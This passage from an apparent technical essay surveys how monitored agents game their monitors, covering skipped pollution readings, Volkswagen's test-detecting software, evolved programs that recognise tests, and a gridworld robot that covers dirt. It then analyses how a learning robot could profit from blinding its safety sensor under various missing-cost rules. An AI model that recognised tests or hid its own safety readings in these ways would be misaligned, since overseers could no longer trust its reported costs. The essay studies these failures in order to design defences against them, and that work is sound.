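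### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face costly controls and its government can lose federal highway money. Monitoring is also expensive, because technicians have to collect the filters by hand. According to 1993 EPA figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling every sixth day. The EPA therefore let many sites sample only every sixth day, and it published each year's sampling dates in advance.

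*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared satellite measurements from monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites over 13 years. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. It dropped on the sampling day and returned to its usual level the next day.

Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so there are few other explanations. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to game the calendar. He found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Around 490 six-day sites that eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed.

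After those closures, pollution rose on the former sampling days, which were one day in six, and stayed about the same on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on sampling days rather than moving them to the days in between.

The gap was also larger when a low reading was worth more. It exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it disappeared when that level had been far below the limit. The warehouse robot has the same incentive, since a false "nobody near" reading helps it most when its cost budget is tight.

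If ground-level particles follow the satellite measure, a 1.6% gap means the official record understates the true average by about 1.3%. With a 7% gap, a county that reported exactly 15 micrograms would have a true average of about 15.9. These errors are small, but they matter for a county near the limit.

Zou suspects local governments more than factories. Factories rarely have last month's readings, and in a county with many polluters somebody would have to coordinate them. Many cities issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. That is only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap. Counties with large gaps tended to have many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below capacity and can shift production easily.

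The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports a similar analysis for 2014 to 2020, but its results differ from Zou's. It estimates that pollution was about 9% higher on off-days at sites that sample every third day, and its result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive. Zou had found a clear gap at the six-day sites and a statistically insignificant gap of less than 0.3% at the three-day sites. The two studies cover different years and use different pollution estimates, but the discrepancy is still large, and the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

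The inspectors also checked each site separately. Of 423 sites that didn't sample daily, 151 had significantly worse air on average on the days they weren't sampling, while some others had better air. The inspectors did not identify malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses.

Some polluters may be able to evade a monitor without knowing its schedule. In 2017, Texas gave a company readings from a monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after a similar allegation. Adjusting to live readings is closer to what a learning agent does, because the agent gets feedback after every action.

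The EPA limited release of the calendar in December 2024 and committed to stop posting it. This probably helps against factories, but state and local agencies still receive the dates, and Zou's evidence suggests that local governments exploit them. Anyone who watches a technician collect two filters can also easily work out a fixed cycle. Random dates would be harder to exploit but would make the technicians' rounds more expensive.

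### Monitors that stop on bad days

In September 2013, officials closed two of three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political retribution, and traffic backed up for days. A nearby particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse had stopped recording three days before the lanes closed, so the traffic can't have caused the outage. It lasted 13 days, the monitor's longest in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, but others suspected that someone had switched the monitor off to keep it from recording the traffic fumes.

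In the United States, state agencies run the air quality monitors that show whether they comply with federal limits. Many of these agencies also forecast air quality, so they often know about a bad day in advance, and the rules let a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. Because nobody can tell from one outage whether it was an accident, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) examined several years of monitoring records in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*.

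Mu and colleagues used public pollution alerts as a record of when the agency expected bad air. Their test has three steps:

1. Find the share of scheduled readings that the monitor delivered in the seven days around each alert.
2. Subtract the share it delivered on ordinary days, between 11 and 30 days before or after the alert.
3. Move the alerts to random dates, recalculate the difference, and repeat this 5,000 times to see how often chance alone produces one as large.

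The firehouse monitor normally delivered 88% of its readings. In the seven days around each of its 21 alerts, the share was 10 percentage points lower on average, and the random dates produced a difference at least that large only 1.4% of the time. On the alert day and the day before, the share was almost 29 points lower, a 33% reduction.

The sample is small, since a 33% reduction means readings on 12 or 13 of the 21 alert days instead of the expected 18 or 19. It still gives a rough estimate of β, the strength of selection in the earlier formula for coverage under selection. Missing readings were about 3.4 times as common as usual, which corresponds to a β of 1.2 if hiding an alert day is worth 1 and hiding any other day is worth 0. β would be lower for a typical monitor, because Mu and colleagues picked this one as an example that was already under suspicion.

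They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. If no agency had timed its outages, about 5% of the monitors, or 68, would still have crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. About 159 did, or 11.7%, and the excess came from monitors that delivered fewer readings around alerts. The average monitor showed no sign of strategic shutdowns.

About 60% of the suspicious monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix area, 23 of 86 monitors were suspicious, while Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few suspicious ones. The test does not use location, so this clustering suggests that particular agencies were responsible.

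Mu and colleagues argue that dropouts on polluted days probably weren't all accidents, such as those caused by weather that both traps pollution and breaks equipment. They trained machine-learning models to predict missing readings from the weather, and the models did no better than always guessing "not missing". The particle monitors have to work at concentrations up to at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and over 99% of daily readings were below 100. A failed quality check usually removes a long block of data, whereas these gaps were short. A monitor was also 56% more likely to be suspicious if its county already exceeded a federal limit, and an accident shouldn't depend on a county's legal status.

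EPA officials suggested a more innocent explanation: agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a polluted spell. That could explain why readings start to go missing before the alert, but it is less convincing for the alert day itself, when the monitor should be ready. Even well-meant maintenance on those days makes the record understate pollution. Mu and colleagues estimate that particle levels at the suspicious monitors were above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days.

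A 2022 EPA analysis, described by the EPA Office of Inspector General, is consistent with this pattern. Across the network, missing data were no more likely on polluted days, but 79 of 1,343 particle sites had a higher share of missing values on those days. Such sites would be hard to find through manual audits. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points, while the agency submits roughly 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers.

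Mu and colleagues also model the agency's choice. The agency pays to take each reading and faces separate penalties for recorded violations and missing data. In the model, it reports clean days first and reports violations only once it has no clean days left. It reports every day only if the penalty for one missing reading is at least the cost of taking that reading plus the fine for one more violation. If the penalty for missing data is small, the agency reports no violations. A large enough penalty makes it report some, but the days it still leaves out are all days with violations.

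### Hiring an outside firm

An obvious remedy is to have somebody else run the instruments, as China did with its air-quality monitoring stations in 2016. Until then, cities operated their own stations, and the promotion of city leaders depended partly on the readings. Officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower particle counts, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms and paid the operating costs itself so that no city would pay its own monitor.

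But the cities could still give the firms other work. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) examined 431 contracts between local environmental agencies and these six firms. After the reform, the probability that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the firm that ran its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms. The average before the reform was 12.5%.

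Reported fine-particle pollution then fell by 6%, according to conference slides by Fisman and colleagues (the underlying estimate is 5.4%). Satellite estimates for the same places changed by only 0.1%, with a margin of error of about 3% in either direction. Pollution may therefore have fallen slightly, but probably not by 5% or 6%.

Cities did not assign these contracts at random, which makes the comparison weaker than Zou's. However, the readings did not drift before the contracts, as would be expected if cities had rewarded firms that were already reporting low numbers, or if firms had reported high numbers until they got a contract. The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose top official was still young enough for promotion. After a contract, air-pollution penalties fell for plants near the stations compared with plants farther away, while penalties for noise and water pollution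 didn't change.

Fisman and colleagues did not catch anyone tampering with a station after the reform. Their evidence that the method was spraying water is plausible but circumstantial. The drop in readings was smaller in rainy periods, when spraying would have less effect because rain already washes particles out of the air.

The stations in these cities probably gave false readings, which the system accepted as valid. An independent second sensor is a good defence against this, but the Chinese firms were formally independent when they took over. If a warehouse relies on a ceiling camera to check its robots, the company that maintains the camera shouldn't also depend on the robots' owner for other business.

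Some responses to monitoring don't involve false readings. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that Chinese local governments concentrated on cleaning up the areas near automated monitors, where pollution fell 3.2% relative to areas farther away. People near the monitors got cleaner air, but the readings no longer represented the rest of the city.

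### Recognising the test

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The signals the software used included steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reports that according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

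Like the altered random number generator, the cars passed because the test was fixed and known in advance. Measuring the same cars on ordinary roads would have helped, but more accurate instruments would not have, because the testers' instruments already measured the exhaust correctly.

Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but similar behaviour can evolve without anyone planning it. Joel Lehman and colleagues recount an older example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who simulate evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

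Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. This helped, but the programs then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by comparing each program's copying rate in the main environment with that of its ancestors.

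These programs evaded Ofria's test without planning to. The test deleted the ones that copied quickly while being tested and left the ones that happened not to. Training would similarly favour a warehouse robot that drives behind pallets. Random inputs stop an agent from recognising the test, but the anecdote suggests that an agent that faces only one short test can still gain by misbehaving occasionally.

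### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a measurement gap into a small simulation and trained an agent in it. Osei points out that most earlier evidence consists of catalogued exploits that someone noticed afterwards. With a deliberate gap, the experimenter can measure exactly how much of the agent's score is undeserved.

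The agent is a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares. Four squares are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, including covered ones. This count is the *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the designer wants. The *true reward* is the number of loads that reach the bin, and the agent never receives it in training.

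Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts and found that their proxy rewards, which were based on the sensor's count, were nearly equal. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the one that carried dirt to the bin averaged a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6.

Osei then trained an agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's count, with small extra rewards for moving towards dirt and, when loaded, towards the bin. It ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0, having covered two squares and delivered nothing. Nobody had directed it to the rug, but covering raises the sensor's count by as much as a delivery does and takes one action instead of a whole trip.

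Osei gave a second agent a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the 40-step episode ended. Training subtracted twice this cost from the reward. This agent also reached a proxy reward of 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads.

The cost has an unusual property, which Osei proves for this environment:

proxy = true + cost.

Each term is a total for one episode, and "proxy" means the rise in the sensor's count since the episode began. The proof goes through what can happen to a piece of dirt. If the agent covers it, or picks it up and never delivers it, the count and the cost each rise by 1. If the agent delivers it, the count and the true reward each rise by 1. Dirt the agent leaves alone changes none of the three. The cost therefore equals the undeserved part of the score, which is the proxy minus the true reward, even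 though nobody measures the true reward during training.

The identity also guarantees that if some mechanism keeps the agent's accumulated cost at or below K in every episode, the true reward is at least the proxy total minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei didn't test this version. The cap limits undeserved reward but doesn't ensure that the agent cleans the floor, because an agent that does nothing also satisfies the guarantee, with a proxy total, cost and true reward of zero.

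For the second agent, the totals were 3 = 2 + 1. Osei describes this agent as free of both exploits, but with no covering, a cost of 1 can only mean that it ended the episode still carrying a load. This may be because the learner discounts the future by 5% per step. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, while a penalty of 2 at the end of the episode counts for less than 1 if the end is at least 14 steps away, so the agent can gain by picking up a last load early and keeping it.

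The sensor's count for the first agent starts at 20 and ends at 23, which means that three squares changed, but Osei's check of the identity lists a rise of only 2. One of these figures seems to be wrong, although the proof doesn't depend on them.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the cost. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the first agent's. The demonstrations evidently mattered, but Osei doesn't report an agent that had them without the cost. The comparison also uses one final run of each agent on one fixed layout.

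A bigger limitation is that Osei wrote the penalty after the exploits were known. It penalizes covering dirt and failing to deliver it, which are the only two ways to cheat in this world. If the robot could also push dirt under the bin, the sensor's count would rise without a penalty, and the identity would no longer hold. A list of penalized exploits is incomplete in the same way as a fault model.

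The simulator also records every use of the rug without error. A real cleaning robot would need another instrument to detect that it had covered something, and the robot might find a way to evade that instrument too. Still, the experiment gives reasonable support for penalizing an agent when it interferes with its own sensor, if someone can observe the interference reliably.

### Would a self-test have caught any of this?

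In most of these cases, the instrument had nothing wrong with it:

| Case | What the agent exploited | Deliberate? | Could the instrument's self-test find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-day sampling | When the monitor was on | Probably | No, the readings were accurate |
| Pollution alerts | The freedom to skip readings | Probably, at some monitors | No, but the gaps were visible |
| Chinese stations | Influence over the operators | Probably | Only if someone had altered the sensor |
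| Volkswagen | A recognisable test | Yes | No, the readings were accurate |
| Self-copying programs | A recognisable test | No | No, the measurements were accurate |
| Cleaning robot | A sensor that can't see under a rug | No | No, the sensor worked as designed |

Even 99% diagnostic coverage would have made little difference for these instruments, because coverage concerns component failures. These agents mostly left the components alone and exploited when, where or under what conditions the instrument took its readings. The most useful evidence came from a second record that the agent couldn't control, such as satellite data or the simulator's count of delivered loads.

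None of these cases involves a safety sensor on a machine that works around people, and the only agents that learned or evolved their behaviour did so in simulations. The air pollution percentages don't carry over either, because they measure how much dirtier the air was, not how often a sensor misread. To get such a rate for the warehouse robot, an engineer could train one policy with the safety cost and one without it, then use a ceiling camera to count how often each ends up with a blocked sensor. A much higher count for the policy trained with the safety cost would be direct evidence of selection.

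The incentives may also differ. The US agencies skipped readings under rules that mostly ignored missing days. A robot that has to stop whenever its sensor drops out loses deliveries, so it has an incentive to avoid dropouts. But if its software records a penalty of 0 for every missing reading, the robot has the same incentive as the agencies to lose readings that would count against it.

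## What does a constrained learner do when a safety reading is missing?

A training program needs a cost for every step, including steps on which the sensor gave no reading. If nobody writes a rule for those steps, the existing code still determines their cost. Suppose the warehouse robot's software sets the cost to 1 if the measured distance is below 1 metre and to 0 otherwise, and that it receives a dropout as "not a number" (NaN), the standard marker for an undefined value. Any less-than comparison with NaN is false, so the cost is 0. A programmer could just as easily have set the cost to 0 if the distance is at least 1 metre and to 1 otherwise, and every dropout would then get a cost of 1. The two versions give the same cost for every valid reading, so ordinary software tests probably wouldn't reveal the difference.

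Other rules are just as easy to adopt by accident. Some software keeps the last reading until a new one arrives, and a data-cleaning step may fill gaps with the average. Suppose the robot spends ten steps too close to a person, which should cost 10, and its sensor drops out for exactly those steps:

| Rule for a missing cost | Recorded cost of the ten steps | Recorded cost if nobody had been near |
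|---|---|---|
| Record zero | 0 | 0 |
| Hold the last reading, which was safe | 0 | 0 |
| Fill in the average of 0.02 per step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Assume the worst | 10 | 10 |

### Which rules make blindness profitable?

The robot benefits from losing the sensor whenever the filled-in cost is lower than the cost the sensor would have recorded. Under the average rule, a dropout adds 0.02 to the recorded cost on a safe step and subtracts 0.98 on an unsafe one, so the robot does best if its sensor works in empty aisles and fails near people. Under the hold rule, the recorded cost stays at 0 until the sensor recovers if the sensor cuts out just before the robot reaches a person, but stays at 1 if it cuts out a step later. Of the four rules, only the worst-case rule never lets the robot benefit from a dropout.

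The learner can find this by trial and error, as it did with the pallet. Suppose each of the ten steps earns 3 units of reward and the weight on cost, λ, is 4. With a working sensor, the close pass is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so training discourages it. With the sensor out, the pass is worth 30 under the zero rule and 29.2 under the average rule. If a loose connector sometimes cuts out on a ramp, a few early episodes will combine the ramp with a person nearby. Those episodes score about 40 points higher than the same pass on level floor, so training makes them more common.

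The hidden steps also let the robot exceed its budget. The constraint limits recorded cost to 25 per episode, so a robot that hides ten unsafe steps under the zero rule can still take 25 visible ones, for a true cost of 35. Under the average rule, the true cost is 34.8. Training won't correct this, because λ responds only to the recorded cost.

Deleting the blind steps from the data still assigns them a cost. If the software adds up the remaining costs, the effect is the same as recording zero for the blind steps. If it averages the remaining costs and scales back up to 1,000 steps, the effect is the same as filling in that episode's own average. With 15 unsafe steps among the 990 visible ones, the ten hidden steps then add about 0.15. Deletion also removes any reward earned on the blind steps, which would discourage some dropouts, but the reward for a delivery usually comes at the end of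 the trip, when the sensor is working again.

### Monitored decision processes

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of missing feedback with two linked parts, an environment and a monitor. The model is written for reward, and the changes needed for a safety cost come later. The *environment* has the usual states and actions and produces a reward at each step. The *monitor* has its own states, such as whether a sensor is on, and its own actions, such as asking for a reading. Together these determine whether the learner receives a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "reward not observed". Actions in the environment can also change the monitor's state, as when a robot drives out of a camera's view. The monitor has a separate reward, which is negative if monitoring uses up battery or somebody's time.

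The learner's goal is to maximise the total of both rewards, including environment rewards it never observes. A missing reward therefore reduces the learner's information but doesn't change its true score. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is as bad as if the owner were home, and the robot should not learn that damaging sensors is a good way to avoid negative feedback.

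They then tried several rules on a grid of nine squares. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping on a penalty square and −0.2 for each step on which the learner asked for monitoring. In all 100 repetitions, a learner that counted ⊥ as 0 walked over the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for monitoring only where it expected a positive reward.

A second learner skipped the update whenever the reward was missing. It could never learn the value of an unmonitored move, so it accepted the penalty for monitoring at every step. When a button on the grid switched monitoring on and off, the learner moved at random whenever the monitor was off. Deletion can therefore make a learner seek monitoring or make it useless without it, depending on the algorithm.

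The only method that worked in every version kept a table of the average observed reward for each environment state and action, and used that average whenever the reward was missing. A square that earns −10 while monitored then also counts as −10 while unmonitored. For the warehouse robot, an accurate table would give a cost of 10 for the ten hidden steps, because the same driving had a cost of 10 when the sensor was working.

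A table is impractical for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same scene twice. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced it with a neural network that predicts the reward, and tested this on a simulated plant-watering robot. When only half the room had monitoring, the robot still watered the plants properly in both halves. Then they put cacti in the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earned −1, but the robot never saw that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

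To fix this, they trained 500 reward predictors from different random starting points, repeatedly drew ten of them, and improved the policy against the most pessimistic of the ten. One unfamiliar type of plant had been watered about 4 times per episode on average, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policy cut that to about 0.8 and watered the ordinary plants slightly more. This method helps only where the predictors disagree, so if all 500 made the same wrong guess about cacti, the robot would keep watering them.

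### Assuming the worst about rewards nobody can see

Some rewards may never be observable, for instance because no sensor covers part of the building. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) treats every such reward as the lowest possible one. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest. The learner can never see the third path's result, so it assumes the worst and takes the path to the gold.

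This choice is *minimax-optimal*, meaning it has the best guaranteed result. The learner can't distinguish its true situation from others that differ only in the unseen rewards. Raising one of those rewards can't lower any policy's total, so every policy's worst case is when they all have their minimum value. The learner can therefore set them to the minimum and solve an ordinary problem, and the best policy for that problem has the best guarantee. However, the learner gives up the treasure even if the treasure is there.

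Pessimism conflicts with the way many learners explore. A common approach is optimism. The learner assumes that anything untested is good, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is lower than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show how this fails when rewards are hidden. In their example, a small coin lies near the start of a corridor and a large one at the far end, and the learner can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic learner never presses it. It expects both coins to be excellent, so it takes the nearer one, sees no reward that would correct its estimate, and repeats this.

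A pessimistic learner has the opposite problem. It avoids whatever it hasn't observed, so it may never find out that an action is fine. Kazemipour and colleagues deal with this by running two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the learner assumes the worst about rewards it has never observed and otherwise uses its observations. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and earns an artificial reward for actions that might reveal a reward for the first time. After n failed attempts to see a particular reward, its upper estimate of the chance of seeing it next time is

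1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets the level of confidence (and is not the strength of selection from earlier). With β = 3, or about 95% confidence, the estimate is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the learner gradually stops trying. The allowance for observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number. If the logarithm has base 2, that is about 10 of the first 1,000 episodes.

This method did significantly better than the exploration strategy from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about the same in the other 5. In one task, some squares had a reward of −10 that was never visible. The new learner came to avoid them, while the older one kept visiting them. Learning was much slower when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. This fits the paper's theory, in which the upper limit on the number of poor steps is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest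 non-zero chance of observing a reward. When the learner knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

The task with hidden squares favoured pessimism, since the hidden reward really was the lowest possible. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older strategy would eventually find the right policy in such tasks if it started from pessimistic estimates. Their own method counts visits to each state and action separately, so it would need changes before it could run on anything like a real robot.

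### The monitor must be truthful

All these guarantees assume that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that every reward the learner sees is correct and the only possible fault is a missing reward. In sensor terms, the guarantees cover dropouts but not false readings.

Parisi and colleagues give an example with three locations, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1, for a total of 0. A round trip between B and A earns −10 and +2, for a total of −8. If the software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, as is common, both trips seem to earn 0. No reward is missing, so a rule for missing rewards makes no difference.

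The tall pallet in the warehouse causes the same problem, because the software records a valid cost of 0. Kazemipour and colleagues' method would handle this worse than a dropout, because a single observation switches off the pessimism for that state and action. The false zeros would also lower the average that the learner uses for later gaps.

Training may also look normal when the costs are false. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) studied Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. They proved that it still converges if the false costs are bounded and are always the same for the same state and action. But it can converge to a policy that the adversary chose, and under some conditions the adversary can produce any policy by falsifying costs in only some of the states. They also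 calculated how small the falsification must be for the adversary's target to be unreachable. A pallet that always blocks the sensor in the same way meets the consistency condition without an adversary, so a smooth training curve is poor evidence that the costs were right.

### From reward to safety cost

For a safety cost, the worst value is the highest one, so the pessimistic rule enters the maximum for every missing reading. If the monitor is truthful, each recorded cost ĉ is then at least as high as the true cost c, and

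E[sum of c] ≤ E[sum of ĉ] ≤ d.

If each missing reading is recorded as the maximum cost, any policy that keeps the recorded total within the budget d also keeps the true total within it. The maximum must be known, which is simple for a cost of 0 or 1 and harder for costs that grow with the size of a violation. Dropouts that the robot can't avoid also count towards the total. A learned cost table would be less strict, since it would use the maximum only where it has no observations, but the guarantee would then depend on how accurate the table's averages are.

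Kazemipour and colleagues' proof doesn't transfer so easily. Their learner picks the single best action in each state, but the best policy under a cost budget sometimes has to choose at random between a fast action and a safe one. Their exploration bonus would also have to change sign, because a learner that is optimistic about cost assumes untested actions are safe. The observe episodes are the most awkward part, because a robot that looks for costs it has never seen will drive up to people to find out what happens. This kind of exploration belongs in a simulator or a test hall with dummies.

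Other work on constrained learning also questions whether costs are available. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) notes that rewards and costs can rarely be observed in practice, and in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) the learner has to infer both the cost function and its limit. Those methods are for cases in which nobody has managed to define the cost, whereas the warehouse robot's cost is well defined but its measurement is missing.

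The learner in a monitored decision process always knows the state of the environment and lacks only the reward. The warehouse robot, however, relies on its proximity sensor for both, so a dropout hides the person as well as the cost. The robot then can't easily use a table of past costs, because it doesn't know which row applies.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) measures how much reward is lost to this kind of uncertainty in a small grid example. With a cost limit of about 0.692, the best policy earned a reward of 4.162 when the learner could see the state. With noisy and ambiguous observations, the best policy found earned 3.426, or 18% less. That policy also tended to take a roundabout route along the edge of the grid from some of the unsafe squares.

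In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) consider a learner whose choice of action sets the chance that it sees the full state. They show that the learner can plan as if it committed to a whole sequence of actions between observations. This suggests that the warehouse robot should estimate the risk of an entire stretch without observations before entering it, while it can still see who is nearby.

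### Readings that are wrong by a limited amount

Robust constrained learning relaxes the truthfulness assumption a little by allowing observations to be wrong within a fixed distance ε. Xu and colleagues, whose outside attacker corrupts what the agent sees, first work out which actions the policy might take if an attacker shifted its observation by up to ε. They then calculate the long-run cost on the assumption that the attacker always causes the most expensive of these actions:

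Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × average of [max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over every action a′ the attacker could cause there, and γ is slightly below 1 so that later costs count for less. Training keeps this worst-case cost, instead of the ordinary expected cost, below the limit.

The method was tested on four simulated tasks against an attacker that tried to both raise cost and lower reward. In one task, the average cost under attack was 1.6, compared with 242 for a learner without robust training. In another, robust training only reduced it from 2.7 to 2.4. A simpler attacker that only tried to raise cost did more harm to the robust learner in all four tasks (15.6 compared with 3.8 in one), although the paper calls the other attacker the worst case. A rival method trained against the simpler attacker also withstood it better in all four. The measured costs therefore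 apply only to the attackers tested and are not a guaranteed maximum.

In principle, a limit that holds for every error up to ε should also hold when the agent causes the error itself. But Xu and colleagues calculate the cost from the true state, so their attacker can mislead the agent about where it is but can't change the cost recorded for being there. The warehouse robot's false readings do lower the recorded cost.

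One way to adapt the idea is to record the highest cost of any distance within ε of the reading, which amounts to the wider safety margin described earlier for consistency checks. In a dropout, every distance is possible, so the recorded cost is 1. The worst-case rule for missing readings is therefore the same rule with an unlimited ε.

Robust training still fails against the pallet, which can change a reading of half a metre to "nobody near". An ε large enough to cover that error would give every reading a cost of 1. The robot needs other evidence that its errors are small, such as the comparison with a ceiling camera discussed earlier. Without it, robust training protects only against noise and small manipulations, and an agent that can choose its own errors has an incentive to choose a large one.

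### What silence means

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each reached the worst-case rule in 1981. They argued that if a seller can always prove a product's quality at no cost, buyers should take silence to mean the lowest quality. As with a truthful monitor's reading, the proof can be withheld but not faked.

Suppose the robot passes people in stretches of ten steps, that the number of unsafe steps is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that the robot can choose whether the sensor is on. If the software counts each missing stretch as 5 unsafe steps, the average, the robot keeps the sensor on for stretches with fewer than 5 and turns it off for the rest. The missing stretches then average 7.5. If an engineer raises the figure to 7.5, the robot also leaves the sensor on for stretches with between 5 and 7.5 unsafe steps, and the ones still missing average 8.75. Further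 corrections bring the figure closer to 10.

These steps require someone to keep revising the figure. Parisi and colleagues note a related way their model differs from economic models in which one party controls what another sees. Their monitor is a fixed process with no goals, so the learner is the only decision-maker. A rule that always counts ⊥ as 0 never responds to what the learner does, so the learner can keep benefiting from it. Their learner that used this rule revealed good results and hid bad ones, much like a seller with gullible buyers.

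Real sensors also fail by accident, and this changes the result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if a seller sometimes has no evidence to show, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of those. In the warehouse example, let q be the share of stretches on which the sensor drops out by accident. The revisions then stop at

10 / (1 + √q),

and the total share of stretches without a reading is √q. If 1% of stretches are missing by accident, the figure settles at about 9.1. The robot hides every stretch with more unsafe steps than that, so 10% of stretches have no reading, and nine in ten of those are missing because of the robot's choices.

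A charge of 9.1 is accurate on average, but it overcharges most of the accidental dropouts and undercharges the worst stretches by up to 0.9, so the robot keeps hiding them. Only a charge of 10 removes the incentive entirely, and it overcharges the accidental dropouts even more. As with the pollution monitors, a single gap doesn't show whether it was accidental or deliberate, but the overall rate of gaps can show that some are deliberate.

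## How large must the charge for a failed or missing instrument be?

A charge of 10 for ten blind steps removes the agent's incentive to hide them, because the system detects every dropout. Other faults may go undetected, so the charge for those must be larger than what the agent saves by hiding steps.

### The basic condition

Suppose that causing fault i saves the agent g_i in safety cost, that the tests detect it with probability c_i, and that each detection adds a charge κ. On average, the fault changes the recorded cost by c_i·κ − g_i. The agent gains nothing from it if

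c_i·κ ≥ g_i.

For a fault that hides ten unsafe steps, g is 10:

| Chance of detection | Charge needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 200 |
| 0 | No finite charge is enough |

Economists use the same arithmetic for fines. In their encyclopedia entry *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If the authorities catch an offender with probability p, the fine should be the harm divided by p, so that the expected fine equals the harm. Their formula starts from the harm instead of the offender's gain, but the two are equal for the warehouse robot, because a hidden unsafe step saves the robot 1 and the designer has set the harm at 1.

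Both the saving and the charge are in units of safety cost, so the weight λ multiplies both and cancels out. A smaller charge can look sufficient at one value of λ and fail at another. In the earlier example, ten steps past a person earned 30 units of reward and λ was 4. An expected charge of 7.5 cancels the 30, so the robot would do just as well to keep its distance. But if λ later falls to 3, the hidden pass is worth 7.5 while a visible one is worth 0, and hiding pays again. With an expected charge of 10, the hidden pass is never better than the visible one, whatever λ is. (If the fault also brings extra reward r, such as a shorter route behind the pallets, the expected charge has to be higher by r/λ.)

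False alarms also raise the required charge. If the robot incurs the charge with probability f even when it caused no fault, causing one raises that probability by only c − f, so the condition becomes (c − f)·κ ≥ g. With f = 0.01, the required charge hardly changes at c = 0.99, but at c = 0.05 it rises from 200 to 250.

### Rare detection with a large charge

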